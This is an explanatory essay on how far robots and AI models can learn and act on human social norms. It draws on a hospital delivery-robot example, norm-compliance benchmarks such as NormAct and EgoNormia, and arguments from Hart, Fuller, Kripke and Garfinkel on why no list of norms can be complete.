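# Whether robots can learn the full range of human social norms, and how to build norm-respecting robots step by step

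## What a social norm is and what respecting one asks of a robot

Social norms are the unwritten rules of everyday conduct, such as waiting your turn, lowering your voice in a library, and letting people out of the lift before you get in. People learn most of them without being taught and follow them without much thought. Robots do neither, and this has become a practical problem as they have moved out of factories and into places where people live and work. *CSIR* (2026), a paper on delivery robots that have to find their recipient, names two robots, Moxi and TUG, that already carry items around hospitals to relieve the nursing staff.

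A robot of this kind might be carrying clean linen down a ward corridor where two nurses stand talking, one by each wall, with the shortest route running between them. A considerate porter with the same load would do several things that no job description mentions. The porter would slow down some way off, then go round behind one of the nurses if there were room, and otherwise wait for a pause and say a quiet "excuse me". The porter would also keep the trolley clear of doorways while waiting, pull in to the wall if a patient came past on a bed, and not call out that the linen had arrived.

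The hospital robot TUG did few of these things. Bilge Mutlu, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked hospital staff what they thought of it, and *New Scientist* printed some of the answers, reposted online as *How do people react to a robot colleague?*. One worker complained that the robot "doesn't have the manners we teach our children". A nurse had threatened to kick it in the camera for announcing its arrival during a phone call. Yet staff on the post-natal ward liked the same robot with the same settings, and one called it "my buddy". Mutlu's explanation was that a relaxed ward could tolerate interruptions that a busy oncology ward could not. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, which summarises the research, also reports that staff on the acute ward hardly tolerated the robot. Because TUG behaved the same way on both wards, nobody could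 have found the fault by examining the robot alone.

### The definition

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives the most useful definition for a designer. It defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. *Prevalence* is the share of the community that follows the norm. *Normative demand* is how strongly people demand that others follow it. Ordinary English expresses degrees of demand with words ranging from "suggested" to "required" for things one should do, and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for things one should not.

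A norm's prevalence and the demand for it usually rise and fall together, but not always. When customs change, people may go on demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Other norms are widely followed but only mildly demanded, because people benefit from following them anyway. A robot that only counts how often people do something will therefore misjudge how much they mind when somebody does not. Malle and his co-authors leave punishment out of the definition, since a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever needs to punish anyone.

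Context is a larger part of this definition than it first appears, because it includes the place, the time, the activity, and who is present and in what roles, including the robot's own. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned were specific to one scene. This was early research and the exact figure may not hold up elsewhere, but the finding fits what happened to TUG.

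In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle gives three reasons for wanting robots to follow norms: with norms, people know what to do, can predict what others will do, and know whose job a task is. He also guesses that people know more norms than words. Prediction matters most in a corridor, where a nurse who knows that porters go round people will keep talking instead of watching the trolley.

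### Habits, values, laws and conventions

Malle and colleagues class taking milk in coffee as a widespread preference because it is common but nobody insists that other customers do it. Queueing for the coffee, however, is a norm. A robot that learned only from watching the café would see two common behaviours and could easily treat them as the same kind of thing. Values such as fairness and dignity differ from norms because they apply to many actions in many settings, and they are too general to specify which side of a nurse a robot should pass on. Before a robot can use a value such as "respect patients' dignity", somebody has to turn it into instructions such as "do not enter while the curtain is closed".

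In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes social norms from laws and moral norms. The state lays down laws explicitly, naming the people they bind and fixing the penalty, whereas social norms are vaguer and nobody can usually say when they began. People follow social norms on condition that others do, so "nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues. Moral norms are not conditional in this way, so "everybody else was doing it" does not excuse an atrocity.

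According to Bicchieri, a person follows a social norm when they believe that enough others conform (an *empirical expectation*), believe that enough others think one ought to conform and may punish those who do not (a *normative expectation*), and prefer to conform given those two beliefs. A convention, such as a shared signalling code, needs only the empirical expectation, because anyone who wants to be understood already has a reason to use the same code as everybody else. A social norm also needs the normative expectation, because people are tempted to break it. The line between the two is not sharp. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives driving on the correct side of the road as an example of both. Keeping right in a hospital corridor probably starts as a convention and also becomes a norm once people tell off anyone who meets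 a bed on the wrong side.

Malle, in the Robohub essay, counts it as an advantage of robots that they will have no selfish interests that conflict with norms. But TUG's behaviour suggests that software built to save time can conflict with norms in much the same way. The robot spoke over people's phone calls because that minimised delivery time, according to *Innovation: teaching robots some manners*, a magazine article on Mutlu's work. Someone has to program such a robot to give weight to manners as well as speed.

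Bicchieri's account and the definition by Malle and his co-authors agree on most cases, but her conditions concern what individuals *believe* about the community, while theirs concern what the community actually does and demands. The difference shows up with norms that most people privately dislike. Suppose every nurse on a ward waits for a senior doctor to finish chatting before asking an urgent question. Each thinks the custom is silly but believes the others approve of it. Bicchieri counts this as a stable norm because the expectations that sustain it are all in place. Malle and his co-authors would also count it as a norm, as long as the nurses keep holding each other to it. A rival definition by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), requires that a significant proportion of the group actually hold the attitude,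 in this case approval, and that a significant proportion know this. On that definition, the custom would seem not to be a norm.

The dispute matters in practice to someone designing a robot, because "Do you think one should wait?" and "Would your colleagues expect you to wait?" get opposite answers on this ward. Answers to the second question predict what people will do, but they don't settle whether a robot should help maintain a custom that everybody dislikes.

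### Writing a norm down

Norms come in three types. A prescription requires the robot to do something, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission makes it optional. Malle and colleagues put all three on one scale. They write D(A, C) for the standing of action A in context C, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Values in between show how strong the demand is, so "frowned upon" lies somewhat below 0.5 and "suggested" somewhat above it.

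They prefer this to the more obvious form, "if C, then A is required", because standard logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. At a swimming pool, "if this is a library, one must whisper" and "if this is a library, one must shout" would both be true. Treating D as a relation between an action and a context avoids such results.

Part of the corridor might look like this. The numbers are invented, and on a real ward the staff would have to supply them.

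| Action A | 3 p.m., two nurses talking across the corridor | 3 a.m., corridor empty, patients asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to walking pace | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Travel down the middle | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Announce the delivery aloud | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Stop in a doorway | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Travelling down the middle is the same physical movement in both columns, but it interrupts a conversation in the afternoon and bothers nobody at night.

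The values affect the robot's behaviour only if they reach the *planner*, the part of its software that turns a goal and an observation into a sequence of actions. In Malle and colleagues' proposed scheme, prescriptions create goals, and their demand values set the priority of those goals. Permissions leave existing goals unchanged, and prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when a step towards it is forbidden. So at 3 p.m. the robot has to slow down as well as deliver the linen. The planner rejects the shortest route, down the middle, because of its 0.1 value, and tries the route behind one nurse. If that is too narrow, the robot waits, and the 0.1 for doorways restricts where it can wait. Checking every possible action against every known norm would soon overwhelm any computer, which is one reason they favour robots that work in few contexts.

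A value at the midpoint of the scale can hide disagreement. If ten of twenty staff members say the robot must greet people it passes and ten say it must not, the average is 0.5, which reads as "optional", although none of them thinks so. Malle and his co-authors mention a proposal that would help, which is to attach a confidence interval to each value and treat its width as a measure of prevalence. With twenty answers, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.72, wide enough to suggest disagreement. But confidence intervals shrink as samples grow. Four hundred people split in the same way would give about 0.45 to 0.55, and the interval would barely reflect the disagreement. A designer does better to keep the individual answers and to store separately the share of people who actually follow the norm.

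### From seeing the scene to repairing a mistake

To respect a norm in the corridor, the robot has to go through five steps. It has to perceive that two people are facing each other and talking. It has to recognise which norm applies. It has to plan a way to deliver the linen while respecting that norm, and then carry out the plan. If something still goes wrong, it has to repair the mistake, for example by backing off and letting the nurses finish. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, divide the task slightly differently, into learning, representing, activating and applying norms. Their division describes the internal abilities the robot needs, while the five steps describe what it must do on each trip.

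Engineers have built working versions of the middle of this chain. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first detects obstacles and people's movements, then computes several collision-free paths. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, judges those paths by what people in the scene would expect, and the controller drives the robot along the path the model selects. In tests in four kinds of social setting, the robot spent less time inside people's personal space than robots using the comparison methods. The view Malle and his co-authors held in 2019, that recognising who is doing what, in which role and in which space, was out of reach for a machine, is now out of date.

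To a bystander, a failure at any step looks like the same rudeness. If the robot rolls between the two nurses, its sensors may have registered two obstacles but no conversation. It may have registered the conversation but had no norm for it, or had the norm but given more weight to arriving on time. Even if the robot correctly planned to wait, a separate piece of software might have interrupted the nurses by calling out "delivery" on schedule. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of robots in hospitals, quotes a nurse who was with a patient from the recovery room when the lift let them out in the basement because a robot was using it. They had to wait there until the robot had finished. The nurse could not tell from this whether the robot had no means of detecting a patient, no rule about patients going first, or a rule that was outweighed by the schedule.

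The repairs differ completely, though, so a designer needs to find the broken step. One method is to do a single step for the machine and see whether the rest then works. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can work out unknown norms while doing a task, provides an example. The model GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task and complied with the norm in the same attempt in 44.0% of cases when it had to discover the norm, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Most of its trouble therefore lay in discovering the norm rather than acting on it. This result covers software agents in a simulated setting. A real robot must also sense its surroundings and move through places such as crowded corridors, so it may well fail at a different step.

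### What "learning a norm" can mean

Claims that a robot has learned a norm are hard to compare, because people use the phrase for at least four different achievements.

The most modest requirement is to predict what people approve of, which a system can do without being part of a robot. If it is shown a picture of the two nurses and asked whether a robot may pass between them, it answers as most people would.

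Representing a rule requires more than behaving in line with it. The system must store the action, the context and the strength of the demand in a form it can state, compare with other norms and revise. Good behaviour does not prove that it can do this. Malle and colleagues object on this ground to several learning methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers what their behaviour aims at. Such a machine may copy a pattern well but be unable to say whether it is a norm, a habit or just a comfortable way to move. Watching a classroom, it would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules the pupils follow. It also cannot notice that two norms conflict, because it has no stored norms to compare.

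Most people on a ward care mainly about whether the robot acts on the norm, and a system can predict and represent a norm well without acting on it. *NormAct* (2026), a test of whether AI planners follow norms that nobody has mentioned to them, scores the sequence of actions and ignores any explanation the system offers. A violation on the way counts as a failure even if the robot ends up in the right place. Testers use "norm compliance" to mean that the robot did what the norm requires, whatever its reasons and whether or not the linen arrived.

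Malle and colleagues use "compliance" in a stricter sense, to mean following a norm *because* others follow it and demand it. In people this may rest on what *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* calls a "sense of should", a learned unease about letting down other people's expectations. A robot could comply without the unease, as long as its behaviour depended on those expectations and changed when they did. Suppose a new ward manager asks staff to step aside for deliveries, and after a month everybody does. A delivery robot with a fixed rule to wait behind people would keep waiting, even though staff now expect it to pass.

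Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can tell a norm from behaviour that is common but that nobody demands, with mixed results. In *Reading the Room* (2026), language models joined a simulated debating community as newcomers. They picked up its real norm but also copied its unnecessary behaviours, even when they were penalised for doing so. *NormGym* gave all the background agents a pointless habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm, although its joint success fell below 100% on two of the eight norms tested. The model had already solved all eight perfectly, so this test shows it at its best, and *Reading the Room* is probably the better guide to how such models behave in general. A corridor robot with a handful of narrow norms can manage without this ability, as long as a person watches for changes in the ward's customs and updates the rules.

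## How many norms machines already know, and how far they act on them

Nobody has counted the norms that an adult knows. In the Robohub essay, Malle guesses that people know more norms than words, based on a small exercise in which you pick ten words at random from the dictionary, see how many norms come to mind for each, and then consider how each norm varies with the situation and the people in it. The word "door", for example, brings up knocking, holding it for the person behind, keeping the doorway clear and closing it softly at night. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, so even if the guess is several times too high, there are too many norms to enter into a robot by hand.

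Malle and colleagues found early on that 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene each, which suggests why the total would be so large. Each new kind of place seems to bring almost a full set of its own norms, so a robot that had mastered a few places would still have to learn most of the norms for the next one. At that rate, someone who can behave properly in 500 kinds of scene, with 20 norms in each, would need more than 9,500 norms. The count depends heavily on wording, though, because "lower your voice" in a library and "lower your voice" on a hospital ward could be counted as one norm or two.

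Any single scene looks more manageable. Among the eight norms that people named most often for a scene, agreement ranged from 94% for the most common to 21% for the eighth, and people tended to mention the widely shared norms early. So a scene seems to have a few norms that nearly everyone thinks of and others that most people do not. People listed norms as they came to mind, so someone who forgot to mention one might still agree with it and object when a robot broke it.

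Researchers have nevertheless tried to write down norms in bulk. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) is a collection of rules of thumb about everyday situations. NormBank (2023) ties each norm more closely to its context. It has more than 150,000 entries, each with a setting, a behaviour, a label ("taboo", "expected" or "normal") and sometimes further conditions, such as the role of the person acting. The labels correspond roughly to prohibition, prescription and permission. An extra condition can change the label. For example, talking in a hospital corridor is normal until the patients are asleep. NormBank provides no data on how quickly its entries would go out of date. Such collections now serve mostly as test material or as a reference for AI models, because language models have picked up many norms without anyone listing them.

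### Predicting what people approve of

Predicting what people approve of is the most modest kind of norm learning, and the easiest place to see how many norms machines have picked up. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, eating and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. Some of the 555 combinations, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, are ones few people have probably ever thought about. A group of Americans, coincidentally also 555, each rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 five times per combination to estimate the average rating Americans would give, and averaged its answers.

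GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 people gave ratings closer to the group's average. This comparison slightly favours the model because it could answer 6.43, while a person had to choose 6 or 7. When the researchers rounded the model's answers to whole numbers, it was still more accurate than 553 of the 555 people. They repeated the test in August 2025 with three newer models.

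| Model | Average error (points on the 0–9 scale) | People beaten, answers with decimals | People beaten, whole-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at telling which behaviours were more acceptable, with estimates that accounted for 91% of the variation in the human averages, against 89%. But its estimates were further from the averages themselves. Which matters more depends on the robot's design. A robot choosing the less rude of two routes only needs to rank them correctly, whereas one that refuses any action rated below 3 needs accurate ratings.

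The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. People rated reading in church about 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, though GPT-5 rated it too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading" to mean hymn books and scripture, while the models treated it as ignoring the service to read a novel. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low. The word "mumble" has negative connotations, but mumbling is the considerate way to speak in a cinema. A hospital ward at night has many such exceptions, where behaviour that is mildly rude elsewhere becomes polite.

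Models tend to share these errors. When one model rated a behaviour too high or too low, the others usually erred in the same direction, and correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Asking a second model to check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

The headline result is open to objection because the models had to predict an average, while the people only had to give their own view. Someone who sees nothing wrong with phone calls on buses, but knows that most people do, counts as inaccurate in this study. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard. That is plausible for church and job interviews, but it can hardly be true of every rating.

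A follow-up by members of the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), largely removes the problem. This time 320 people also estimated what Americans in general would say. Six language models clearly outperformed the average person, which is a weaker result than beating nearly everybody, but the comparison is fairer. People did badly partly because they tended to give extreme answers, treating behaviour as simply right or wrong. Their errors differed from person to person, so averaging several people's estimates improved accuracy greatly, while averaging several models' estimates helped very little. Combining estimates from people and models gave the best results. A designer drawing up demand values for a ward therefore has good reason to put a model's numbers next to those of several members of staff.

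These results concern the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) covers 90 societies and found that newer models estimate the differences between countries at less than half their real size. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models overestimate how much people punish and intervene after somebody breaks a norm, even though several commercial models judged appropriateness much as people did. A model may therefore correctly identify an action as frowned upon but misjudge how strongly people disapprove, and a robot that relied on it could be too cautious to complete its deliveries.

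Rating a behaviour is also easier than applying a norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* tested whether language models intended for robots could use unstated norms to work out what a request refers to. For example, if somebody clearing a table asks for "the cup" to go in the sink, a person knows to take the dirty one. Even the strongest models could not make such inferences consistently.

### From phrases to pictures and video

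A phrase such as "reading in church" already identifies the one behaviour and the one setting that matter, but a robot has to find what is socially important among everything its camera records. In the corridor, that includes two nurses, a fire extinguisher, a noticeboard, an empty wheelchair and a half-open door.

Models do perform worse when pictures replace words. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) wrote short stories about five familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six versions. In some, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character broke it and got away with it, was gently advised or was scolded. In the most complicated version, a bystander also scolded the other bystanders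 for not objecting. The researchers turned all thirty stories into four-panel comic strips and asked five models eight questions about each, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly from the text and 83.58% from the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%. The drawings probably explain part of the drop, since praise is hard to show in a comic panel and a few strips could be read as showing a different norm. An outside reader matched all the official answers on the text stories about knocking but only 95.83% on the strips. The models are now old, and Chowdhury and colleagues set most of the official answers themselves. The first question also makes the test easier, because asking what the norm is reveals that there is one to look for.

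Video filmed from a person's own point of view is much closer to what a robot sees. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses such clips for 1,853 multiple-choice questions. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action from five and then the best justification for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly worse than giving the same answer every time.

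The researchers deliberately chose situations in which norms conflict, wrote plausible wrong answers and threw out questions that a model could answer without seeing the video, so the 53.7% does not mean that a robot using this model would be rude half the time. The test is good for locating errors. When Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 representative questions, they traced more than 70% of the failures to misjudging norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

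In a pilot experiment using the same videos, *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an answer option describing an action already happening in the clip. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points in one comparison and by 30 in another, because models kept choosing that option. An action taken from an unrelated video had no such effect. A robot that copied the actions it saw would often be wrong, because norms depend on roles. A nurse in the corridor may properly lean into a conversation to ask a colleague something, but that doesn't mean the linen robot should.

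### Acting on a norm that nobody mentions

In all these tests, the model has to judge behaviour. A delivery robot is only told to take the linen to room 12, and it must notice any norms that apply along the way by itself. *NormAct* reproduces this situation in simulation, which makes it the most useful test here for judging a robot's planner.

The test has 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The planner receives a first-person picture of the scene, a second picture with every object numbered, an ordinary goal, and a fixed list of actions such as moving to an object, speaking to someone, opening a door and waiting. It can revise its plan as the scene changes, for up to three rounds. In one task, the planner is visiting a friend's house, and the friend asks for help finding a ball that is in somebody else's bedroom with the door open. The planner could walk in and fetch the ball,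 or stay outside and tell the friend where the ball is. Both achieve the goal, but only staying outside respects the norm. Every scene offers a choice like this, and the researchers checked that each goal could be achieved without breaking the norm.

Three planners, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, each attempted every scene three times, with more help each time. The first prompt gave only the goal, such as going to the trash bin across the road. The second added a broad reminder ("Please follow traffic rules"), and the third added the rule itself ("Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road"). There were 1,650 trials at each level of help.

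Given only the goal, the planners achieved it in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 trials, nearly half, they achieved the goal but broke the norm. The broad reminder raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. The share of trials in which the planners both achieved the goal and followed the norm rose from 20.3% to 34.5% with the reminder and to 50.6% with the stated rule.

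Without help, compliance varied by task, from 68.7% for not interrupting a conversation to zero for both putting a mop back after cleaning the floor and washing a used bowl after eating. The two zeros may not reflect real failures, because both norms apply after the goal is complete, and a planner that stops as soon as the floor is clean has arguably followed the instruction. However, leaving both tasks out raises average compliance only to about 30%, so the main result does not depend on them. In the bedroom task, where the norm applies before the goal is complete, compliance was 0.7% without help and 71.3% with the rule stated.

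The planners seem to have failed at crossing the road for a different reason. Compliance was 37.3% without help and 38.7% when the instruction mentioned the crosswalk, so not knowing the rule cannot have been the main problem. The planners may not have found the crossing in the picture, or may not have planned to walk to it before crossing the road. On a ward, a robot with this fault would keep breaking a norm even if staff kept repeating it.

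The researchers also used an AI model to sort the failures by cause. Planners failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of all trials without help, but in only 12.5% when they were given the rule. The share of trials in which a planner sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are rough, because a human checker who could see the model's labels agreed with only 81% of a sample. The direction is still believable, because a planner has to recognise a norm before it can fail to balance it with the goal.

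### Why looking norms up barely helped

One possible remedy for planners that break unmentioned norms is to give them a large collection of norms to consult. NormAct tested this with Gemini 3 Pro. For each scene, a search program used the goal, the visible objects and the location to find the five best-matching entries in NormBank, and added them to the planner's instructions. NormAct compared this with other kinds of help, including a plain description of the relevant facts in the scene that did not state the norm.

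| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Note written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The 150,000 norms raised compliance by about three percentage points, while the description raised it by more than 45, nearly as much as stating the rule outright. For the queueing task, the description included only the fact that several people were already standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. It didn't need to mention waiting one's turn, because a model that can predict Americans' opinions of 555 behaviours already has the norm for queues. On its own, Gemini 3 Pro had failed to treat the people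 in the picture as a queue that affected its errand.

A collection of norms cannot easily supply that missing step. The search matches on objects and places, so a scene with a parcel, a counter and some people may bring up norms about parcels, counters and people. But the queueing norm applies because the people are standing one behind another, waiting for the same thing the plan requires. Unless something registers that relation, the search may never return the norm, or may return it as one of five general remarks, with nothing to connect it to the scene. In the hospital corridor, a robot that has registered only two obstacles with a gap between them can do little with "do not interrupt conversations". It would probably be enough to tell the robot that two nurses are talking and that its route runs between them.

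The comparison is somewhat unfair to the collection. Nobody checked whether the five entries were relevant, so a better search might improve the result. People who knew which norm was at stake wrote the descriptions and picked the facts accordingly, and choosing the facts is a large part of the problem. Some descriptions also go beyond the facts. The one for the bedroom task includes an instruction to consider whether to enter, which nearly gives the answer. So 67.1% is better read as an upper estimate of what a neutral description would achieve. The description also made Gemini 3 Pro more hesitant about the job itself, and it achieved the goal in 67.5% of scenes instead of 77.6%.

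Looking things up did help in *EgoNormia*. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it could consult five similar cases from the same collection of videos, but only to 41.3% with five random cases. Two differences probably explain this. First, Rezaei and colleagues retrieved worked examples from similar scenes, which show how particular facts lead to a particular action. A general rule does not show that. Second, their question already asked for the appropriate action, so the model did not have to realise for itself that manners were at issue.

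The small trained model in the table is the most practical of these aids, because it needs no person to describe each scene. The researchers trained a vision-language model with two billion parameters, small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, on 1,100 artificial images. It learned to write a short note on what it could see and which norm applied. Its notes identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance. When the small model received only the goal and no picture, joint success fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so it was using the picture as well as the task. However, it had a considerable advantage because its training images covered the same eleven tasks as the test. It only had to recognise which of eleven familiar norms applied, and the researchers did not test it on new ones, so we don't know how it would cope with them. This is a serious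 weakness in a general-purpose robot, but much less of one in a robot that needs only a few norms on one ward.

These experiments suggest that the models' greatest weakness is recognizing when a norm applies. They know most of the norms, at least American ones, and the *EgoNormia* errors suggest that they usually see the people and objects too, but they often fail to connect the norms to what they see without a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any of the NormAct planners, showed the same pattern in NormGym. The next greatest weakness is acting on a norm. Even when given the rule, the NormAct planners achieved joint success in only about half of their trials. None of these simulations tested steering, braking or the noise of a real corridor.

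The linen robot's designers would therefore do better to give it a reliable way to detect the few facts that matter on that ward, such as two people talking, a bed approaching or a drawn curtain, than to lengthen its list of norms. The robot would then pass those facts to its planner in plain words before the planner chooses a route.

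## Why no list of norms is complete

Four older arguments, from law, philosophy, sociology and computer science, suggest that a team could never complete a list of norms, even if it extended the list from 150,000 to a million. The arguments differ in strength, and not all of them apply to robots that learn from data instead of reading a list.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known argument. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A car plainly counts as a vehicle. Roller skates and a child's electric toy car share some features with cars but lack others, and the word "vehicle" does not settle whether they count. Hart calls this *open texture*. A general rule may work smoothly in most cases, but at some point its application becomes uncertain.

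Hart also explains why adding detail to a rule can't settle every case in advance. The people writing the rule can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never considered. Some cases will therefore still need a fresh decision. Guidelines for interpreting the rule reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, because they are also general rules and have doubtful cases of their own.

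The part about aims matters most for robots. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but they never decided whether quiet matters more than the pleasure children get from toy cars. Reading the rule more carefully won't settle that question, so somebody has to decide it. Suppose a ward manager tells the linen robot's designers that it must not stop in doorways. She is thinking of patients' rooms, and may have no view on the wide opening between two corridors until the robot stops there and somebody complains.

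A designer could define a doorway as any opening less than two metres wide, and a rule about doorways would then give an answer everywhere. Hart objected that fixing a rule's meaning in this way decides future cases "in the dark", including some that the rule's makers would have wanted to decide differently. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, this was his main point, and he was giving advice about how to apply rules more than a theory of language. On that reading, a list of norms could answer every question, but some of the answers would be bad.

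Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, thought that even the clear cases were less clear than Hart supposed. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagines local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Although the truck is a vehicle, it is far from certain that the rule should keep it out. He also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, dozes off sitting upright. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The law was aimed at people like the second man, even though only the first has slept.

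The doorway rule has the same problem. A robot that parks in the doorway of a disused storeroom breaks the rule and bothers nobody, while one that stops just short of a patient's door may obey the rule and still shut the patient in. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) describes Fuller as holding that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. A designer need not go that far, because most trips down a corridor are ordinary and the rule's plain wording works for those.

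Hart also says that a norm can safely become a flat rule when very few circumstances outweigh it and people can list most of the exceptions, as with the rule against killing. The standard "take reasonable care" cannot become a list of actions, because what counts as reasonable depends on too many things. For a delivery robot, "do not run into people" resembles the rule against killing, and "keep out of the way" resembles the standard of care.

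### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a stranger difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Under some interpretation or other, any action at all can be made to fit a rule, so it is hard to see how a rule tells anybody what to do next, even in a clear case. Saul Kripke turned this into an argument in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus":

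*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits both operations. The sceptic says that if you mean to go on as before, you should have answered 5.

The sceptic assumes that if you meant plus, some fact about you must make this true, and then considers the candidates. Your past answers fit both operations. You may have had a general instruction in mind, but the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction as easily as the word "plus". Your dispositions, meaning the answers you would give if asked, don't settle the question either. They don't cover numbers too large for you to handle, and *Rule Following* points out that they sometimes differ from the rule, because people make mistakes. If no other fact about you settles which rule you were following, then nothing about you does. Kripke called the resulting view, that nobody means anything by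 their words, "insane and intolerable", and he presented the argument as Wittgenstein's without endorsing it. Philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong.

Engineers face a milder version of this problem. Suppose the linen robot has learned to pull in to the wall after 300 encounters with hospital beds, all with patients on them. Its record fits both "give way to beds" and "give way to patients on beds", but these rules differ when a porter comes along with an empty bed. Hart noticed the same problem in teaching by example. A boy who watches his father take off his hat in church cannot tell just from watching whether it matters which hand he uses. The engineer can at least add encounters with empty beds to the training data.

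No amount of training would satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but the sceptic's doubts apply equally to a human porter and to anyone who does arithmetic. These doubts are a problem for the theory of meaning and give a hospital no special reason to distrust robots.

### What everybody leaves unsaid

Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people make sense of each other in everyday life, asked students to write an ordinary conversation on the left of a sheet and what the speakers understood by it on the right (*Studies in Ethnomethodology*, 1967). In one example, a husband tells his wife that their four-year-old, Dana, managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asks, "Did you take him to the record store?" The question seems unrelated, but it makes sense because she knows that Dana used to need lifting, that a parking meter means they stopped somewhere together,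 and that her husband had been to the record store that day. The right-hand column is much longer than the left, and more could have been added to it.

Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks called this the "et cetera" problem. *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On* (Burns, 2025) recounts Sacks's observation that any description could be extended indefinitely. A rule likewise has an unwritten last clause, roughly "and so on, allowing for whatever else matters here". Even people whose job is to apply written instructions depend on this clause. *Ethnomethodology* (vom Lehn, 2017) mentions Garfinkel's study of coders, who sort information into categories and often had to rely on considerations that were not in their instructions.

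The argument starts from the premise that people need unstated background knowledge to apply a rule. Writing some of that knowledge down produces more sentences, which people need further background knowledge to apply, so the writing never ends.

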